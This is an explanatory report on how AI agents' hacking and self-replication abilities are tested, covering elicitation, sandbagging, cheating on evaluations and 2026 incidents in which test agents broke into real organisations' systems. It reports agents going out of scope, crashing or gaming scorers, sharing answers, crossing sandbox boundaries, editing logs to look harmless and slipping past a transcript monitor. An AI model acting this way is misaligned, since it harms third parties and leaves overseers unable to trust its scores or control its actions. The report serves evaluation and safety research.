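A few researchers have added active defenders to their test networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) describes simulated networks in which one AI agent attacks and another defends. Without a defender, attacking agents succeeded between 41 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the network. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network, it kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. On a simulated company network that Claude defended, the attacker took three times as long and compromised 45 percent fewer machines.

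These results support the suspicion that success rates on undefended networks, like Palisade's and the Toronto group's, would fall sharply if defenders responded to the attacks. They do not show by how much, because the attackers in this study were not trying to replicate and the results differed greatly between the two networks.

A defending agent also needs elicitation. The researchers gave both defender models the same general instructions, not adapted to either. If better instructions would have made the defenders more effective, the results make the attackers look stronger than they are. In a test with an AI defender, either side can underperform, so the measured success rate could be too high or too low.

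RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. It reports that one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. This could happen in a real attack, but in a test it gives the later model credit for the earlier one's work. Testers can prevent this by restoring every machine to its original state between runs, though they would skip this step if they wanted to measure how agents build on one another's progress.

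### The other things testers can change

The budget has the best-documented effect. For the remaining choices, the evidence ranges from one good comparison to none at all.

In Palisade's replication tests, models refused the task more or less often depending on how the instructions framed it. There seems to be no published measurement of how much the wording changes the success rate once a model has agreed to try.

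**Harness.** The clearest result is still the gain of almost 40 percent that AISI measured on software engineering tasks. In their work on token budgets, AISI and Irregular could not tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from harnesses that let them keep track of a long run. With the same type of harness, newer models benefited more than older ones, which suggests that the model matters.

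Many comparisons vary both the model and the harness. For example, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. A difference between those two scores could come from the model, the harness or both. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ran in Claude Code, so their scores are easier to compare with Claude's, although a harness designed for Claude may suit Claude best.

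Testers can use a token budget for one long attempt or divide it among several short ones, and the choice can determine whether a model succeeds. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each use as much as one attempt of 100 million. On The Last Ones, the ten short attempts would all have failed, because no model finished with less than 30 million tokens, while the first Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in three out of ten long attempts.

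*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared these uses of a budget on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Letting a model submit another answer after a wrong one helped on all five. Making several separate attempts helped most with questions that a model can answer without tools, and least with tasks in which it changes files or settings. Replication is a task of the second kind. Starting a new attempt discards everything the agent has installed, whereas extending the current one lets the agent repair what went wrong.

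The researchers also varied whether the model learned that its answer was wrong. This feedback mattered most on the expert questions and on one of the software benchmarks. In AISI's hacking tests, the agents always learned whether they had completed the task, which an attacker would sometimes not know. Feedback from the test matters less for replication, since an agent can send its copy a question and see whether the copy responds.

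Testers can fine-tune a model on examples of the task before they test it. Neither Palisade nor the Toronto group did this, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how it affects replication. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint suggests that further development can make a model better at hacking, but AISI doesn't explain what Anthropic changed from the earlier checkpoint.

Developers of closed models often run separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and block requests for help with hacking. UK AISI normally switches these off in its tests to measure the most a model can do, and calls this common practice. It also tested the two Astra models on Zero Energy without their safeguards. AISI has not published matching results with the safeguards on, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards would have lowered the success rate. The results show what the models could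 do if someone removed or got past their filters, which is more than an ordinary customer could expect. This distinction hardly matters for an open-weight model, because whoever runs it decides whether to use a filter.

| What testers change | Best published result | Kind of test | Controlled result for replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Framing changes how often models refuse | Replication | Refusals only |
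| Harness | Average success rate almost 40% higher than with a minimal harness | Software engineering | None found |
| Token budget | Up to 59% more steps with ten times the tokens | Hacking | None found |
| Retries | Repeated submissions helped on all five benchmarks | Software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge | None found |
| Fine-tuning | None found | | None found |
| Safety filters off | None found | | None found |

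The effects in the table cannot be multiplied together. A better harness may help mainly by letting the agent use a larger budget. If so, making both changes would improve results much less than their separate gains suggest.

### Why a model may score too low

A model may score too low because its budget is small or its harness is poor, but also because it refuses the task, its tools fail or it underperforms on purpose.

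Refusals are the easiest of these to find, although some are only partial. An agent may do most of a task and leave out the part it objects to, as some models did in RepliBench, and an automatic scorer will record this as an ordinary failure. Broken tools can also be mistaken for a lack of skill. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study of AISI's tests, covers 6,390 transcripts and reports both refusals and faults in the agents' tools. Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times, its tools fail in 20 attempts, and it succeeds in 40 of the other 80. The testers would report a success rate of 40 percent, although the agent succeeded in half of the attempts where its tools worked.

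A model may fail because the task is impossible. AISI found that one of its hacking tests could not be solved because of a configuration error, so testers could have learned nothing about a model from its failure there. AISI says its software for building such tests encourages testers to check that each task can be solved. Checking is harder with a range like Zero Energy, where nobody deliberately built in a route to the goal.

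Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because a capable model can deliberately make mistakes that look ordinary. More tokens and retries would not help, since the model could fail every time. A model that stops improving as its budget grows may have reached its limit, but the harness or sandbagging may also be holding it back, and the curve looks the same in each case.

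AISI found no sandbagging when it searched its own transcripts. In December 2025, it reported that it had also tested ten detection methods in an "auditing game" to learn how well such searches work. Such tests are necessary because finding no sandbagging is reassuring only if the search would have detected any that was there.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is unlikely to settle the question. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had tried to cheat did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A sandbagging model is trying to fail rather than breaking rules to succeed, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be more honest.

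### Why a model may score too high

Cheating raises a score without improving the skill that testers want to measure. AISI counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or breaks the task's rules to reach the goal. All five models AISI analysed tried to cheat in some runs, by searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target, or probing the testing software for the answer. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

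Successful cheating affects a success rate more than attempted cheating does. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, for successful cheating. On Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, agents solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3 percent of runs, usually by finding the answer online. On an internal test the figure was 4.8 percent. Agents were meant to exploit a particular flaw in the target server, but they crashed it instead, and the scoring program counted this as a success. If an agent passed 20 percent of runs on such a test, nearly a quarter of those passes could be false.

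A replication test can have similar gaps, such as a scorer that accepts any reply to a greeting. Whether a shortcut counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded Qwen's weights from a public site, which is a good way to replicate Qwen but would not work for a model whose weights are secret.

AISI manually reviews transcripts before publishing a capability result, and believes that undetected cheating has not inflated its figures. The review takes time and does not always make a test's results usable. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

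Hints also raise scores. The Toronto researchers gave their worm publicly available attack instructions for two machines, and Palisade named the target in its prompt. Both choices are defensible, but a success rate measured with hints doesn't show how often the system would succeed without them. Testers can run the test both with and without hints and report the difference.

Tuning on the test is a less obvious problem. If testers try many prompts or harnesses and publish the best result, they have partly selected for luck. For example, if they run ten wordings 20 times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 20 percent, the best of the ten will show a success rate of about 34 percent on average. Air and colleagues avoided this by averaging over their wordings. To find out how well the best wording works, testers should choose it with one set of runs and measure it with another,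 preferably on new targets.

The same test may use a harness that limits the agent and a scorer that counts crashed servers as successes, and these errors will not necessarily cancel out. Readers therefore can't tell from "we elicited the model thoroughly" whether the published figure is too high or too low.

### What testers should disclose

AISI and Irregular ask testers to publish the limits they set on tokens, turns, cost and time. Readers can then tell whether a model couldn't do the task or ran out of budget. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend reporting success at a range of budgets, stating the rules on retries and feedback, and comparing models only at equal budgets. If success is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is a lower bound for that set-up. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model doesn't complete any harder tasks, so that testers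 know when they can reasonably stop.

Irregular also suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that can no longer recover. The lowest point helps in judging whether an attack would be worth the money, which can't be determined from the success rate alone. Stopping a safety test at that point can be misleading, however, since a well-funded attacker may care more about succeeding than about the price.

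Readers also need to know exactly what the testers ran. *AgentCyberRange* lists the version of each harness, the precise version of each model where one was available, and the company whose servers ran it. Its example prompt limits the agent to 500 rounds. Without such detail, readers could not have told the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview apart. Testers should also report whether safety filters were on, which hints the agent received, and how many prompts and harnesses they tried before settling on one.

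Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help, and stating clearly in the prompt what the agent may not do. They also want testers who use the same benchmark to agree on which tools and information an agent may have. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments, but replication tests still have no common standard. In replication tests, testers should also report the payload model and whether anyone was defending the targets.

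Publishing every detail of a test is risky, because a prompt or harness that makes the test more informative could also make a worm more effective. But most of the information readers need to judge a success rate is not dangerous. For example, testers can withhold the wordings of their prompts and still report that they tried 12 of them, allowed 50 million tokens per run and switched the filters off.

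## Evaluations that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations or people. The agents were trying to solve hacking challenges, and nobody reported that any of them had replicated itself or even copied its weights to an outside machine.

The incidents are still relevant, because replication tests use similar networks and often ask agents to break into machines. But the evidence is observational, since investigators reconstructed the incidents afterwards from transcripts and logs. They can show how a test environment fails and how the failure affects a score, but are much less useful for estimating how often an agent would misbehave given the chance. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)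 reports six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Many of the other agents may never have noticed that they could reach the internet, or never needed to.

### Three ways onto the internet

OpenAI ran agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in a network with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied approved software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The Toronto group had guarded against this kind of failure by also blocking outgoing connections from its physical servers.

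Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular, an outside company, had built them, and each company misunderstood what the other had set up. The prompts wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Four Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems in seven runs, including a run from January 2026 that Anthropic's first search had missed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction clarifying that these models did not escape.

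Meta's case had a similar cause. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. The same contractor was involved in both companies' tests, so the two cases are not independent evidence that such mistakes are common.

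AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so its agents had nothing to escape from.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, draws the same distinction between causes in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. The dates mostly support him. OpenAI's technical report places the Hugging Face break-in between 11 and 13 July and OpenAI's first suspicions on 19 July, after Hugging Face had detected the intruder itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges it could have responded to some early signals sooner. Anthropic found its incidents only when it searched old transcripts, months later in some cases, while AISI took three days to find its own.

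### AISI's 122 runs

AISI was using seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In 10 of the 122 runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the test's scope. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
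| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The number of runs is more informative than the number of actions, which depends on how investigators divide up a continuous episode. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained line of activity. It also left accounts and messages that later agents found and used, so its early decisions may explain several of the nine Mythos 5 runs. The 95 percent Wilson interval for Mythos 5 is 11 to 35 percent, but this assumes the runs were independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

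AISI's set-up contributed in several ways. Some prompts were misconfigured, so agents wrongly believed that they could not solve the task within its scope. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as usual. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing filters. These choices did make an incident much more likely, but they don't explain everything. In some runs, agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The other five models also had internet access and didn't do this in 44 runs, although weaker models may have been less able to.

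### What the failures do to a score

Outside help, like other kinds of cheating, can inflate a score. OpenAI reported that its agents took test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They did not submit those answers because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Submitting them would have made the agents' scores meaningless, even though breaking into Hugging Face takes considerable hacking ability.

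Unsolvable tasks make scores understate a model's ability. ExploitGym estimates that agents cannot complete 30 to 40 percent of its tasks by the intended method, so even a perfect agent that followed the rules would score only 60 to 70 percent. Tasks can also become unsolvable during a run. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours while the agent was still working. In another, the agent accidentally made its target unreachable. The first failure was unrelated to the model's ability, but the second was the agent's mistake and arguably belongs in the score.

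Both errors can occur in the same test. Suppose 35 of 100 tasks are impossible and an agent solves 39 of the other 65. It has solved 60 percent of the solvable tasks, but its reported score is 39 percent. If it also cheats its way to a pass on 21 impossible tasks, its reported score rises to 60 percent. That matches its true success rate on solvable tasks, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that 21 of the 60 passes were false.

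Testers could deliberately include a few impossible tasks, since a pass on any of them would reveal cheating. But Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board where they began working together. Such tasks are therefore a useful check if the network is well sealed, but risky if agents can reach systems outside it.

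About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, shared messages and files. When agents share material, their results are no longer independent, and a large number of runs may contain much less information than it appears to. If n runs fall into equal groups of m that share material, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, a standard approximation is:

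effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 runs in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent runs is about 18. If half the runs succeed, the 95 percent interval is about 29 to 71 percent, compared with 40 to 60 percent for 100 independent runs. If all 100 agents share material, the effective number drops to about two, and launching more agents would barely raise it.

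Sharing also changes the success rate. An agent that finds a ready-made solution does better than it would have alone. But some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so a low score for one of them would not measure what it could do by itself.

In a test of a spreading worm, the copies may be meant to share information. The Toronto worm's copies passed passwords to one another, and the researchers sensibly treated each seven-day run as a single result. A tester then has to prevent sharing between runs, including through anything agents leave on the public internet. AISI could restore its own machines between runs, but that would not have removed the accounts and messages its agents left on GitHub.

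### Did the agents know the systems were real?

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this account and wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. It now describes the behaviour as misaligned, because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

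To test what the models' actions depended on, Anthropic changed the evidence the models could see and restarted them from points in the original transcripts.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Said far more often that it might be real, but acted much as before |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was real | Never continued by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs |
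| Opus 4.7 | Added signs that the target was a real business | Acted against it in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, almost always only reading |

Mythos 5's stated belief seems to have had little influence on its actions. In re-runs from one point in the transcript, it acknowledged that the target might be real about 11 percent of the time without the added signs and about 88 percent with them. It went outside the test in about 45 percent of re-runs either way.

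Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of computer output separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real one. In the incident, the model made that judgement after about 1 percent of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the copies had to answer the question and the original agent could ignore it. But the original agent ignored it only 27 percent of the time, and 72 percent of the time it described the output as part of the simulation.

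Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the test network. The model's actions therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission, not on whether it thought the world was simulated, and it almost never checked that it had permission.

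The third model stopped when it recognised a real company, and in its July post Anthropic cautiously suggested that newer models might be responding more appropriately. But when Anthropic restarted the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of re-runs, so the good outcome in the single original run may have been luck.

These re-runs are also limited because they begin partway through a transcript, so some of the later misbehaviour may come from the model continuing what it was already doing, and because another AI model often has to invent the computer's responses. Anthropic also tested models from the beginning in a simulated version of the challenge. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment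 was fake.

That makes the result hard to apply to real systems. A model that behaves recklessly only when it thinks it is in a simulation is dangerous if it mistakes a real system for one. A simulated test cannot measure how often this happens, because the model's belief is correct there. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

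AISI has not determined what its own agents believed either. In the most serious case, after someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This looks like an attempt to avoid being caught, but an agent that believed it was in a realistic game might do the same to win.

In OpenAI's case, the instructions limited the agents to a particular weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, so a mistaken belief that they were in a simulation does not explain what they did.

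### Obedience or a stubborn tendency

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She sees the incidents as a new form of an old problem, in which a system finds a shortcut that meets its stated goal but not its designers' intentions. She thinks the phrase "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible, and that the more immediate danger is people deliberately giving capable agents the means to cause harm.

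Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, puts more weight on the agents' choices. They repeatedly took unauthorised routes when they looked useful. He argues that this tendency is probably hard to remove, and not a quirk of one company's training, because it appeared at several developers that all had strong financial reasons to prevent it.

Mitchell's reading fits Opus 4.7 well, since that model was told to attack a company and attacked the wrong one. It fits OpenAI's agents less well, because they knowingly broke the rules of their task. The behaviour also occurs when nobody has asked a model to hack anything. Anthropic gave its models simulated programming jobs that they could finish only by crossing the boundary of their sandbox, and Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs.

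In the same experiment, Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary, which gives some reason to doubt that the tendency is as persistent as Hobbhahn fears. But the model took severely harmful actions in a third of the simulated hacking challenges. Developers can apparently reduce the behaviour a great deal in one setting while much of it remains in another, so testers should not assume that a model's good record on programming tasks will carry over to a replication test.

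### Instructions, monitoring and internet access

Anthropic's first post suggested that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents. Its later experiments suggest that such instructions help, but less so as a run continues. When a reminder of the scope was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped in 90 percent of re-runs. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40 percent. The incident runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and some included about 2,000 actions, so testers should not rely on an instruction given at the very beginning. Such an instruction might still work better than these figures imply, since it could stop an agent from starting a harmful course of action.

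Scope is especially hard to specify in replication tests. The Toronto worm had to find and choose machines by itself, so listing every permitted machine in its instructions would have revealed part of the answer. The network has to enforce the limit in such a test, because the agent has been told to spread and cannot tell from its instructions where to stop.

Testers can also give an agent a way to abandon a broken task. When Anthropic told its research model that it could do so without penalty, the model gave up in every re-run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 involved in the January incident tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. This option could make some agents give up on tasks they might have solved, so testers should count abandoned runs separately and check whether the task was broken.

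Monitoring would have helped, but not every monitor would have worked. Anthropic tested an existing monitor that reviews transcripts after a run. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without access to that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. But with the research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. Running one monitor with access to the reasoning and another without it would be a sensible precaution.

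Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. This is encouraging, although Anthropic built the monitors after it knew what to look for. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough.

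The organisations have also changed how they run their tests:

- OpenAI tightened control of its infrastructure, accepting that this would slow research. In late August it was still pausing some work on its models and had delayed the release of Astra.
- Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found transcripts suggesting internet access. It has since strengthened its test environments and set requirements for outside companies that run unreleased models without filters. It also tests new models on simulated versions of the incidents before release.
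- AISI, besides restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, now checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### Independent reviews

The most detailed outside review so far is by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, without payment from the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

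The reviewers' agreement with OpenAI limited the review to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's systems, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The reviewers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but are not confident they would have noticed.

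Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. AISI also plans an independent review by METR and was still working out the scope when it disclosed its incident in August.

On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own agent evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. This result is only modestly reassuring, since Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and still missed an incident.
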